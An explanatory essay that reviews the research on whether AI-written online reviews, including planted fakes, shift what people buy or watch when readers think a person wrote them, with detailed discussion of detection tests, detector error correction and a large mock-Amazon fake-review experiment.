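# Can AI-written reviews change what people choose when readers do not know a machine wrote them?

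## What it means for a review to shift a preference

Online reviews are short evaluations that customers post on shopping sites, on review platforms such as Trustpilot and Yelp, and on film databases such as IMDb. Most combine a star rating with a few sentences of text. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that about 70% of consumers rely heavily on reviews when deciding whether to buy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to generate reviews with a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of writing and produces new text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on a sample of web pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that readers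 mostly cannot tell a generated review from a real one.

The question is whether an AI-written review changes what people rank, buy or watch when they think a person wrote it. A review is AI-written if a language model produced its text, whether or not it is based on a real customer's experience. A change is a difference from what the same people would have chosen under some alternative, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from not specifying that alternative. The answer can differ completely depending on whether the alternative is a page without the review, a page with a human-written review in its place, or the same review labeled as AI-written.

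### What a review supplies, and what it costs to write

A star rating gives a verdict that shoppers can compare across items without reading the reviews. A review's text adds facts, such as battery life or plot, and an opinion about them. It also suggests that somebody used the item.

A short review has limited room for opinions, anecdotes and plot summary. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *GPT as a Baseline for Recommendation Explanation Texts*, asked 120 people to comment on short texts about films, some from IMDb reviewers and some from OpenAI's GPT. One participant complained that a writer "just said how much they like the movie". Others faulted reviews that offered only personal anecdotes. The human texts sometimes left out the plot, while GPT's usually summarized both the plot and the film's critical reception.

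A language model can supply a rating, facts and an opinion as readily as most customers can. But it has never eaten at the restaurant it reviews, so any experience it describes is either a real customer's or made up. This matters under the fake-review rule of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. The agency's staff explain that the rule covers reviewers who misrepresent what happened when they used a product, but not those who merely claim to like something they dislike.

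AI's first effect is to make reviews cheaper to write. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, gathered 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, with an average length of 33 words. They also tabulated OpenAI's prices for text, which it bills by the token, a fragment of a word. In July 2024 the company's GPT-4o mini model cost $0.0006 per 1,000 tokens of output and a quarter of that for input. One dollar therefore bought more than 15,000 reviews of average length, assuming about four tokens to three words and a 200-token instruction for each review. Faking a review still requires an account to post from and a way past the platform's filters, but writing the text now takes almost no human time.

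### AI-written reviews and planted reviews

A planted review is meant to promote or harm an item and is not based on a real customer's experience. Either a person or an AI can write one. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) similarly covers reviews by people who do not exist, who never used the product, or who misrepresent their experience with it. Osborne describes sellers who solicit five-star reviews, often through Facebook, and pay in free products or commissions. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of that year's submissions, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). That figure includes both human and AI-written reviews, but only those Trustpilot caught.

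Honest customers also use AI to write reviews. In *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems*, Tanaka and Inaba (2026) built a chatbot that interviews a customer about a product and drafts a review from the answers. It was instructed to ask at least eight questions. Paid raters compared 100 of these drafts with human reviews from the 5% that Amazon users had voted most helpful. Raters preferred the drafts overall, by 52% of votes to 41%. But they judged that the human reviews contained more actual experience of using the product, by 57% to 34%, even though every draft was based on a real customer's answers.

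Other customers write their own draft and ask a model to polish it. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) treats AI use by customers separately from AI use by platforms, and cites earlier work in which AI paraphrases of hotel reviews resembled one another more than they resembled their human originals. Polishing may therefore make reviews less varied even when it adds nothing false. Yelp's guidelines require reviewers to write their own copy, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

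It is unclear how many of the AI-written reviews on real platforms are honest and how many are planted. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran a detector over Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon camera reviews. The flagged reviews had much the same distribution of star ratings as the rest, which suggests they were not mostly planted raves or attacks, but this evidence is weak. On Yelp, the detector already flagged about 1.5% of reviews before ChatGPT's release and only about 2.3% in July 2023, so more than half of the flagged reviews may have been written by people.

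Lerman and colleagues studied Trustpilot reviews without using AI detectors. They compared verified reviews, which link to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones in the week before and the week after OpenAI released a cheaper or more efficient model or cut a price. Unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point. The researchers interpret this as firms using AI text to attack rivals. The shift is tiny, and nobody identified the AI-written reviews within it. But the method detects only the extra activity that follows each release and survives Trustpilot's filters, so it may miss other AI-written reviews. These findings concern who writes reviews and what they write, and leave open whether any reader chose differently.

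### Three comparisons that people confuse

In a planting comparison, researchers compare a page that includes planted reviews with one that has only honest reviews. In a swap comparison, they compare an AI-written review with a human-written review of the same item. In a text-constant experiment, every group reads the same text, and only the stated author differs.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A distributor wants to promote a dull thriller called *Salt Road*. Researchers randomly split 2,000 people into four groups of 500, and each person picks one of five films to watch that evening. Everyone sees the same honest reviews, but three of the groups also see one five-star review of *Salt Road* that the distributor planted.

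| Planted review on the page | Stated author | Share choosing *Salt Road* |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Text by a paid human | A customer | 35% |
| Text by a language model | A customer | 35% |
| The same text by a language model | AI | 28% |

The planting comparison gives 35% against 20%, an effect of 15 percentage points. The swap gives 35% against 35%, an effect of zero, because both texts persuade equally and the comparison cancels out their shared effect. A newspaper that saw only the swap might wrongly report that AI reviews do not influence viewers, missing the 15-point effect. It would also be wrong to attribute those 15 points to AI authorship, because a paid human's review had the same effect. The text-constant experiment gives 35% against 28%, and this 7-point difference is due to the byline alone.

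Random assignment makes such subtractions meaningful. Chance decides who reads which page, so film buffs and people in a bad mood end up spread about evenly across the groups. If the groups' choices then differ by more than luck would produce, the page caused the difference.

Real experiments fit the same scheme. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, ran a planting comparison with 10,000 people in the UK on a mock Amazon site. Participants chose among five equally priced products, one of which the consumer organisation Which? had classed as "Don't Buy". They were randomly split into six groups. The first saw only informative reviews, while others saw inflated stars on the bad product, either alone or with fake written praise, so the researchers could separate the effects of the stars and the text. Both the stars and the text drew people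 towards the bad product. The fake texts were lightly adapted from existing Amazon reviews, so the experiment tests the effect of planting reviews but does not test AI authorship.

Zhou and Joachims ran a swap in which participants ranked five films, each shown with either an IMDb review or a GPT text. Films with GPT texts took 63 of the 120 top places and the others took 57, a gap that chance could easily produce. Zhou and Joachims had asked GPT for a friendly review without aiming to promote any particular film, and they warn that someone with other goals could prompt it to praise or attack one heavily. Knight and colleagues combined a swap with a text-constant experiment. Their participants read human or ChatGPT reviews with either a true or a false statement of who wrote them, and the four combinations separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

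A swap also holds the number of reviews fixed, though cheap text can increase it. If a model's review persuades no better than a paid human's but a seller can afford a hundred times as many, AI may still substantially change what people buy, and a one-for-one swap would not detect this effect.

### From liking a text to buying a ticket

Experiments also differ in what they count as an effect. Ratings of the text itself are the weakest evidence, because readers can admire a review without letting it affect their choice. Zhou and Joachims found no correlation between how informative or interesting people judged a text and where they ranked the film, and only a marginal one for persuasiveness. The preference votes that Tanaka and Inaba collected are also ratings of the text, so they are weak evidence too.

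Stated intention ("How likely are you to see this film?") comes closer to measuring actual choice, but the answer doesn't commit people to anything. A ranking is stronger evidence because moving one film up pushes another down. An incentivised choice, which has a real consequence for the participant, is stronger still. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, participants had a chance of receiving the product they picked. Actual sales and viewing are the strongest evidence because people spend their own money and time.

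A review can affect readers' stated interest more than their behaviour. *Effects of film criticism on audience interest, attendance, and evaluation* (Badger, 1987) describes a 1985 experiment that randomly assigned 318 students to read a positive, mixed or negative review of the film *Butley*, or a neutral description. Stated interest rose most after the positive review and least after the negative one. Badger then offered the students free passes to a screening. Those who had read the positive review were the most likely to take one, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them. Twelve students attended, including six from the positive group and one from the negative group. That difference looks suggestive, but the numbers are far too small to analyse.

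Sales figures have a different problem, because researchers rarely control which reviews the public reads. Good films earn good reviews and would have sold tickets anyway. In *How Critical Are Critical Reviews?*, Basuroy, Chatterjee and Ravid ask whether critics influence audiences or merely predict what they will do. They found a correlation between reviews and box office, which fits both explanations. A randomised experiment with a modest prize can therefore be better evidence of cause than a large sales record, even though the sales record is closer to what we want to know.

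A review can also change what someone chooses without changing their taste. Someone who watches *Salt Road* because of a planted review may be bored by it and still dislike thrillers. Akesson and colleagues relied on this distinction to estimate harm. They asked a separate sample of 1,000 adults, who had full and accurate information, how much each product was worth to them. If a shopper would value the best headphones at $30 and the worst at $10, a fake review that steers them from the best pair to the worst costs them $20. This calculation is valid only if the review changed the shopper's choice but not how much they value each product.

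Reviews may sometimes change how much people enjoy something. In a controlled experiment with a short film, Jacobs found that strongly negative reviews can reduce viewers' enjoyment, but calls the conclusions tentative. Even a firm result would apply only to one film just after viewing. To show a lasting change in taste, researchers would have to check what the same people choose weeks later, with no reviews in front of them.

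### Reading the numbers

A between-group comparison compares the average answers of people randomly given different versions of the study materials. A within-person comparison compares one person's answers under different versions, or before and after reading. Within-person comparisons need fewer participants because they remove stable differences between people, but answering twice may lead people to guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers. Many studies combine the two. Badger asked each student about interest before and after reading, then compared the changes across groups. Zarco, in *Effects of Online Review Valence on Consumer Attitudes and Behavioral Intentions*, had 117 business students each watch two films, but gave favourable and unfavourable reviews to different students.

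Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how much answers vary. In Lerman and colleagues' data, Trustpilot ratings average 4.18 stars with an SD of 1.47. That is a wide spread for a five-point scale, because most ratings are fives and many are ones. The fall of 0.017 stars they report is about a hundredth of an SD.

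Every estimate also depends partly on which people happened to take part. Akesson and colleagues found that inflated stars alone made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose the bad product, with a standard error of 1.2, which measures how much the figure would typically vary if they repeated the study with new participants. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 8.2 points, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If an interval includes zero, there may be no effect, but the study hasn't proved that, because a small study can miss a real effect. The 5.8-point rise is also a 55% increase, since only about one person in ten chose the bad product without the inflated stars.

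## Checking that readers do not know: can people spot AI-written reviews?

Readers in an experiment on hidden AI authorship must not notice that a machine wrote the reviews, because otherwise a swap comparison would partly measure how they feel about AI. Researchers check for this with detection tests, in which participants read a mix of reviews and judge which were written by humans and which by AI. In most of these tests, people do about as well as they would by guessing.

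### Restaurants and kitchenware

In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) ran an early test with a neural network trained on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews. A second program replaced the food words in the network's reviews with ones that suited the target restaurant. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read 20 reviews of a restaurant, zero to five of them AI-written, and marked any they thought were fake. At the setting that produced the hardest fakes to spot, workers caught 16.2% of the AI-written reviews, and 40.6% of the reviews they marked were AI-written. They noticed repetition more readily than spelling mistakes. In a second round, workers rated the fakes they had missed almost as useful as the real reviews they had accepted, at 3.15 against 3.28 on a five-point scale.

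Two years later, participants in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) saw four reviews at a time and picked the one they thought most likely to be real. They were right 21% to 35% of the time, depending on the website and the model, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, tested whether people could spot reviews written by GPT-4 and paid participants for accuracy. The human reviews were Yelp reviews from 2019, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. In a pilot, participants had often recognized human reviews by their typos and capital letters, so Kovács told GPT-4 to include some. According to Tech Newsday (2024), the 301 participants were native English speakers from five countries, with an average age of 47.

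Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports two experiments, each with different participants. In the first, which mixed 100 AI-written reviews with 100 real ones, participants identified the source correctly about half the time. In the second, participants rated reviews on a scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They judged 53% of the human reviews to be human-written, and 64% of GPT-4's. Education and AI expertise made no difference to accuracy, though younger people did somewhat better.

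The most precise result comes from a study of Amazon reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng and colleagues showed 288 UK adults 50 home and kitchen reviews. Half were real, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest under instructions to vary their length and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Average accuracy was 50.8%, with an SD of 8 percentage points across participants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49.9% to 51.7%. This rules out any useful ability to spot AI-written reviews among similar readers, at least for these 50 reviews; a different set might have been easier. Participants were 67% confident on average, and the more confident ones were no more accurate.

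Participants were also more likely to call a review fake if it had a higher star rating, whether a person or o1 had written it. They therefore identified positive AI-written reviews more often than negative ones, but also mistook positive human reviews for fakes more often. If shoppers behave the same way, they will be less suspicious of a fake one-star review of a rival's product than of a fake five-star review of the seller's own. The task may have encouraged this pattern, because participants imagined flagging suspicious reviews for Amazon's quality assurance department and chose between "Real" and "Fake". Some may have called a positive review fake because they thought a seller had paid for it, without considering whether AI wrote it.

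Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, which scored between 36% and 50%. Most of the models labeled nearly every review as real, and o1 recognized only about 1% of its own. Newer models do far better on longer texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news stories and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. It scored lower, at 79%, on a smaller sample of texts that combined a person's ideas with AI prose, which would include a review that a customer drafted and AI polished. But the documents averaged 751 words, while the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues analyzed averaged about 30, which gives a model much less text to judge.

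### Films

In *An evaluation of LLMs for generating movie reviews*, Sands, Wang and colleagues at UNSW Sydney (2025) gave three models the subtitles and screenplays of six well-known films and asked for reviews in the voices of characters such as a professional critic or an online troll. They then showed five reviews to 50 people: two from IMDb, two from Gemini 2.0 and one from GPT-4o. Accuracy averaged 50.8%, matching the Amazon result, but ranged from 22% to 80% across the five reviews.

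If fifty people guessed at random, between 36% and 64% of them would nearly always be right about a given review. Three of the five scores fall outside that range, so respondents were not just guessing. They shared impressions of particular texts, and some were wrong. Only 22% recognized a harsh, colloquial Gemini review as AI-written, while 72% recognized another that contained the phrase "Okay, here's my review", which anyone planting reviews would delete. With only five texts, replacing one could move the average by ten points, so the study is weak evidence about film reviews in general.

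*Man or Machine* (Sagi and Jabotinsky, 2025) also compared human and machine-generated film reviews, using language measures and participants' responses. The machine texts sounded more confident and used more positive connectives, but used emotion words much as people do. Differences like these could help a careful reader spot a machine-written review, but a difference that software can measure across many texts may not be visible in one short review.

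### Newer evidence

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 detection studies published in 2025 and 2026. Two more of these studies used restaurant reviews. Froehnel and colleagues found that 151 consumers were right 53.2% of the time, and Tuomi and colleagues found that 80 people were right about half the time. Of the 24 results on text of any kind, only two were clearly above chance. Ramos based each confidence interval on the number of people, ignoring how many texts each person judged. This makes the intervals wide and could hide a small real ability to spot AI text. Still, 53% accuracy would be of little use to a shopper.

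None of these review tests used a model released in 2026. Reviews from newer models may be harder to spot, but readers have also had more time to learn what AI writing looks like. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Familiarity with language models did not help on the Amazon reviews, perhaps because the reviews were so short.

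### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends on both discrimination, the ability to tell AI-written text from human text, and bias, a general tendency to answer "AI". To separate the two, researchers need the hit rate (the share of AI-written reviews that readers flag as AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human-written reviews that they flag as AI). When half the reviews are AI-written, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of human-written reviews that readers don't flag. Readers therefore score 50% on average if they flag every review, flag none or guess at random.

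A common measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means readers flag AI text and human text equally often. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy when half the texts are AI-written and readers don't favor either answer. A negative value means readers flag human text more often than AI text.

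| Test | AI-written reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, setting that fooled workers best | 16% | 3% | 0.84 |
| Kovács, second experiment | 36% | 47% | −0.28 |
| Meng and colleagues | 36% | 34% | 0.04 |
| Sands and colleagues | 43% | 38% | 0.14 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages. For Kovács, "flagged" means any review that participants did not judge to be human-written. The 3% for 2017 follows from the share of machine reviews in the surveys, which averaged 12.5%.

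The 2017 workers caught the smallest share of machine reviews, but they were by far the best at telling machine reviews from human ones because they rarely marked a human review as machine-written. Their overall accuracy works out at about 87%, compared with 51%, but they would have scored 87.5% by marking no reviews. The difference from later tests is partly due to the task, since the workers picked suspicious reviews out of a list, while the Amazon participants had to judge every review.

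The chance that a flagged review is AI-written also depends on how common AI-written reviews are. Suppose readers flag 45% of AI-written reviews and 43% of human ones, and 10% of the reviews on a site are AI-written. Out of 1,000 reviews, readers would flag 45 of the 100 AI-written ones and 387 of the 900 human ones. Of these 432 flagged reviews, 10.4% are AI-written, compared with 10% of all reviews, so a flag barely raises the chance that a review is AI-written. It would also be wrong to say that readers "detected 45% of AI reviews", because that implies they could tell those 45 from human reviews, which they flagged almost as often.

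### How common are AI-written reviews on real sites?

Software that flags AI text has false alarms and misses too, so the share of reviews it flags is not the share that AI wrote. If a detector's error rates are known, a simple correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The best academic data on reviews are still those of Knight and colleagues, who used the detector ZeroGPT to score 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews. ZeroGPT's makers advertise a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2%, but it flagged about 3% of Amazon reviews from before ChatGPT existed and about 6% of later ones. If the earlier 3% were all false alarms and ZeroGPT now catches every AI-written review, the true share of AI-written reviews on Amazon after ChatGPT is 3.1%. If it catches only half of them, the share is 6.4%. The same calculation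 for Yelp, where the flagged share rose from 1.5% to 2.3% by July 2023, gives between 0.8% and 1.6%. The true figures could be higher, because ZeroGPT's real hit rate on reviews is unknown and Kovács found that AI detectors also failed to identify GPT-4's reviews. Nearly a quarter of the Yelp reviews were too short to test.

A later figure comes from Pangram, a company that sells detection software. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that Pangram's detector flagged 909 of 30,000 front-page reviews of Amazon bestsellers, but gives no error rate for these reviews. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found no false alarms from a newer version, but they tested it on much longer documents. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of short human-written reviews, those errors would account for about a third of the flags.

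Of the reviews Pangram flagged as AI-written, 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. If many of Trustpilot's verified reviews are also AI-written, Lerman and colleagues' comparison of verified and unverified reviews would understate the effect of cheaper AI.

A high laboratory score does not show that a detector will work as well on other kinds of text. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on AI-written reviews of businesses on Google. It scored 99.98% on F1, a measure that combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Its performance dropped on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and IMDb reviews.

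Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) show how to do the correction properly in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimated the rate of false alarms from web pages that predate ChatGPT and the rate of misses from texts of known origin, and let both rates vary with factors such as language. They concluded that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That estimate does not apply to reviews, because they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and most reviews are shorter than that. The corrected figures for reviews use data from 2023. The share of AI-written reviews is probably higher today, but nobody has measured it well.

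### Judging is not shopping

A detection test tells people that some of the texts are AI-written, which a shopping site does not. In one experiment that Ramos reviews, Kober and colleagues had 21 women converse by text with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample is tiny and a conversation offers more clues than a review, but the direction of the difference makes sense because people who are looking for AI should find at least as much of it as people who are not. So if forewarned readers cannot spot AI-written reviews, unwarned shoppers probably cannot either.

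The same tests probably exaggerate how suspicious shoppers are. Participants in the Amazon experiment called 34% of real reviews fake after being told to look for fakes. Dibia studied unprompted suspicion in 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers voiced a suspicion that AI had written the book in only 4.4% of them. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. These readers were judging books, not reviews, and some may have had suspicions they did not write down. Others used "AI-generated" as a loose insult for shallow writing. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large, and it matters because suspicion alone can lower a review's standing, whoever wrote it.

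Readers' failure to detect an AI-written review also does not show that it influenced them. A shopper can believe a customer wrote the review and still ignore it, while someone who suspects that AI wrote it may still act on what it says about battery life. Detection tests show that an experiment with hidden authorship is possible, but researchers have to measure choices to find out whether the reviews change them.

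### Checking awareness in a choice experiment

A study of choice should ask about authorship only after participants have chosen, because asking earlier would make them look for signs of who wrote the reviews. The first question should be open, such as "What did you notice about the reviews?" Researchers can then ask whether anything seemed odd, and only at the end ask who wrote each review, with "a customer", "a paid writer", "AI" and "don't know" as possible answers. They should ask everyone the same questions, including people who saw only human reviews, to measure how much suspicion arises without any AI text. Whoever sorts the open answers should not know which group they came from.

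The invented *Salt Road* experiment shows why the order of the questions matters. Take the two groups of 500 whose planted review carried a customer's byline. Suppose that, after choosing a film, 15 people who read the model's text and 14 who read the paid human's mention AI in answer to the open question. Asked directly whether AI wrote the review, 225 and 215 say yes. The direct question raises apparent suspicion among the model's readers from 3% to 45%, but the two groups still barely differ. A researcher who asked only the direct question might conclude that nearly half the readers had detected the model's review, even though almost as many said AI wrote the human's.

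Dropping participants who suspect a machine wrote the review can undo the random assignment. People who dislike a review may be quicker to suspect it, so removing them would leave more of the people it persuaded and inflate its apparent effect. If the AI text and the human text arouse suspicion in different kinds of people, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The main analysis should therefore include everyone, with a secondary analysis of only the unsuspicious participants. Researchers who also want to know whether people can tell which of their texts are AI-written can show the texts to a separate group that only judges authorship.

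## How far planted reviews move purchases and viewing

Planted reviews written by people are a benchmark for AI-written ones. If fake reviews by people barely changed what shoppers chose, there would be little reason to worry about a cheaper way of writing them. The best measurement of their effect comes from the mock Amazon experiment by Akesson and colleagues.

### The shopping experiment

The 10,000 participants were representative of UK adults in age, gender and region, and received £2 each for an 11-minute survey in February 2020. They chose a category (headphones at £25, dash-cams at £50 or cordless vacuum cleaners at £150) and saw five products from it on a page that resembled Amazon's search results. Which? had rated one product in each set a "Don't Buy", one a "Best Buy" and three in between, but participants did not see these ratings. They could open a page for each product with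 a description, a star rating and seven written reviews. Everyone had to select one product, and some participants, chosen by lottery, received the one they had picked.

About 1,670 people were randomly assigned to each of six versions of the site, which differed mainly in how they presented the worst product. The figures below add the paper's estimated effects to the results for its comparison groups.

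| Group | Presentation of the worst product | Chose worst | Chose a middling product | Chose best | Average value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest stars and reviews | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% | £58.90 |
| 2 | Inflated stars, honest reviews | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% | £56.10 |
| 3 | Inflated stars, fake reviews | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% | £51.70 |
| 4 | Inflated stars, crude fake reviews | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% | £52.70 |
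| 5 | As group 3, with a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.7% | £51.70 |
| 6 | As group 5, with a warning about fakes | 18.9% | 57.1% | 23.9% | £54.70 |

The inflated stars raised the worst product's rating to 4.8 out of 5, from 2.9 for the headphones, 3.3 for the dash-cam and 3.8 for the vacuum cleaner. The higher rating accounts for the 5.8-point rise between the first two groups. It also moved the worst product up the search page, which sorted products by rating, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stars from that of the better position.

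Fake text had a slightly larger effect, raising the worst product's share by a further 6.8 points (standard error 1.3, 95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 9 points). The paper's introduction gives this figure as "around 6". The text also cut the best product's share by 3.6 points (standard error 1.5), whereas the stars alone had drawn people mostly away from the middling products. Together, stars and text more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product.

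Akesson and colleagues measured the 6.8-point effect by replacing all seven written reviews of the worst product, not by adding one planted review to an honest page. The new reviews were glowing except for one negative review. Group 2 could still read honest reviews that clashed with the inflated stars, while group 3 had lost most of that information. Planting one review among hundreds should have a smaller effect. But participants who never opened the worst product's page did not see the fake text, so its effect on those who read it was probably larger than the average.

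### Why obvious fakes still worked

The fakes in group 3 already looked suspicious, with repetitive phrasing, several reviews posted on the same date and a reviewer called "PlatformCustomer". Those in group 4 were far more obvious. Two praised a face cream. In others, reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money, or complained that it had offered them incentives to change a negative review. These crude fakes still raised the worst product's share by 5.2 points over inflated stars alone. The difference between 5.2 and 6.8 could be due to chance.

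People in group 4 were 3.8 points less likely than the control group to say they had read the reviews. Some may have noticed the general enthusiasm without reading closely enough to find the face cream. Others may have been suspicious but still given the praise some weight. In a 2022 draft, Akesson and colleagues proposed a model in which the second response is rational, because a suspicious review might still be genuine.

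An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a shopper thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest reviewers praise good products 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, while fake reviews always praise. If the shopper is sure a review is honest, praise should raise their estimate of the chance that the product is good from 50% to 80%. If they think the review is 50% likely to be fake, praise should raise the estimate to 60%. Even if they are 90% sure the review is fake, the estimate should still rise slightly, to about 52%.

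This calculation assumes that good and bad products get fake reviews equally often. Suppose instead that the shopper believes 80% of bad products' reviews are fake and good products have no fake reviews. Praise would then appear in 84% of reviews of bad products and 80% of reviews of good ones, so reading praise should slightly lower the shopper's opinion of the product. Suspected fakes can therefore help or hurt a product, depending on what readers believe about the sellers who use them.

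### Who was affected most

People who said they did not trust Amazon reviews were less affected by the standard fakes. Stars and fake text together raised the worst product's share by about 10 points among people who trusted reviews and 3 points among those who did not. But the crude fakes raised it by about 7 points in both groups, so distrust did not consistently protect people.

The size of these subgroup effects is also doubtful. The analysis uses a baseline of 15.3%, but only 10.5% of the control group chose the worst product. The baseline may combine the control group with the warned group, who also saw fake reviews, since pooling them would give roughly 15.3%. If so, the analysis understates the effects on both kinds of shopper.

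The fakes had a larger effect on people who used Amazon more than once a month, so experience with the site did not help either. These shoppers finished the task about 30 seconds faster than the others and were more likely to say they had relied on star ratings and reviews. The effects were also somewhat larger for vacuum cleaners, even though this was the most expensive category. Income made no consistent difference.

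### What the bad choices cost

To put a price on these choices, Akesson and colleagues showed the separate sample of 1,000 adults a table with each product's features, Which? test score and Which? recommendation, and asked for the most they would pay. A computer then drew a random price. Lottery winners who had named a value above that price bought the product at that price with their winnings, and the others kept all the money. Answering honestly is the best strategy under these rules, because overstating the value risks overpaying and understating it risks missing a bargain.

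On average, people valued the best headphones at £25.78 and the worst at £6.49. For vacuum cleaners the figures were £131.88 and £36.38. The researchers used these answers to predict, from characteristics such as age and income, what each participant in the main experiment would have paid for their chosen product if fully informed.

Stars and fake text together cut the average value of people's choices by £7.16. That is 12% of the control group's average of £58.85, which matches the paper's headline loss of $0.12 for each dollar spent. The fake text accounts for about $0.07 of that loss. The standard error implies a range of roughly $0.07 to $0.18 for the total loss, before allowing for any error in the valuations.

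The valuations may exaggerate the harm, because people who saw a "Don't Buy" verdict may have marked a product down for the verdict as well as its features. Half of them valued the worst vacuum cleaner at £9 or less. The loss also depends on the products having equal prices. If a poor vacuum cleaner had cost £40, a shopper who chose it would have spent £110 less than in the experiment.

### What a warning changed

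Group 6 saw the same inflated stars, fake text and endorsement as group 5, along with a banner at the top of the search and product pages. The banner warned that some reviews might be fake and gave advice on spotting them, such as not relying on star ratings alone. It did not single out any product.

The warning banner cut the worst product's share by 5.8 points, or 23%. Most of the people it moved chose a middling product instead, and the best product's share did not measurably change. Warned participants were 4 points less likely to say they had relied on star ratings and 4 points more likely to say they had relied on the brand. The warning seems to have made people more cautious without helping them find the best product. Even with the warning, 18.9% chose the worst product, compared with 10.5% when there were no fake reviews.

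Akesson and colleagues report that the warning reduced the welfare loss by 44%, though the figures in their tables give about 42%. The average gain was £3.01, but the standard error was £1.63, so the confidence interval just includes zero. The evidence that the warning steered people away from the worst product is much stronger than the evidence for how much money it saved them.

### Would real shoppers behave the same way?

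The main objection to the experiment is that participants were not spending their own money and had only a chance of receiving the product. Forty percent did not say they had taken as much time as they normally would when shopping. People might check more carefully before paying £150. Akesson and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but point out that the lottery gave participants a reason to choose what they wanted. About 18% even searched elsewhere for more information.

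Participants also could not leave without choosing or go to another shop. The researchers reply that many people start shopping after they have decided to buy something, and cite a survey in which 77% of respondents went straight to Amazon when ready to buy. This makes the setting plausible for some purchases. But the experiment leaves out shoppers who would have become suspicious and bought nothing, so it cannot show whether fake reviews increase the total number of purchases.

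Participants may also have trusted the reviews because researchers had supplied them. Akesson and colleagues checked this by asking people how much they trusted reviews on Amazon and those in the experiment, and got very similar answers. That is reassuring, though people do not always know what influenced them.

The experiment also ended after one choice. On a real site, disappointed buyers can post negative reviews that weaken the fakes' effect over time. Fakes could also reduce trust in honest reviews, a harm this design cannot measure.

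### From human fakes to AI-written ones

The fake reviews in the shopping experiment date from early 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. To apply the result to AI-written reviews, we have to assume that AI text persuades unsuspecting readers at least as well as these human-written reviews did. We also have to assume that a model can produce the same kind of page, with consistent praise and inflated stars, and get it past the platform's filters.

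The first assumption, that AI-written reviews work as well as the standard fakes, does not require especially good AI text, because reviews for the wrong product and reviews that admitted to payment worked about as well as the standard fakes. This also suggests that better writing may not make a planted review much more persuasive. If so, AI would matter mainly because it lets sellers post more reviews. Experiments that swap human and AI-written reviews test the assumption directly.

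### Evidence from real markets

Sales data mix the effect of reviews with the effect of quality. Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, used Yelp's rounding to separate the two. Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, even though they are almost equally good. If revenue jumps at the rounding threshold, the displayed rating is the likely cause.

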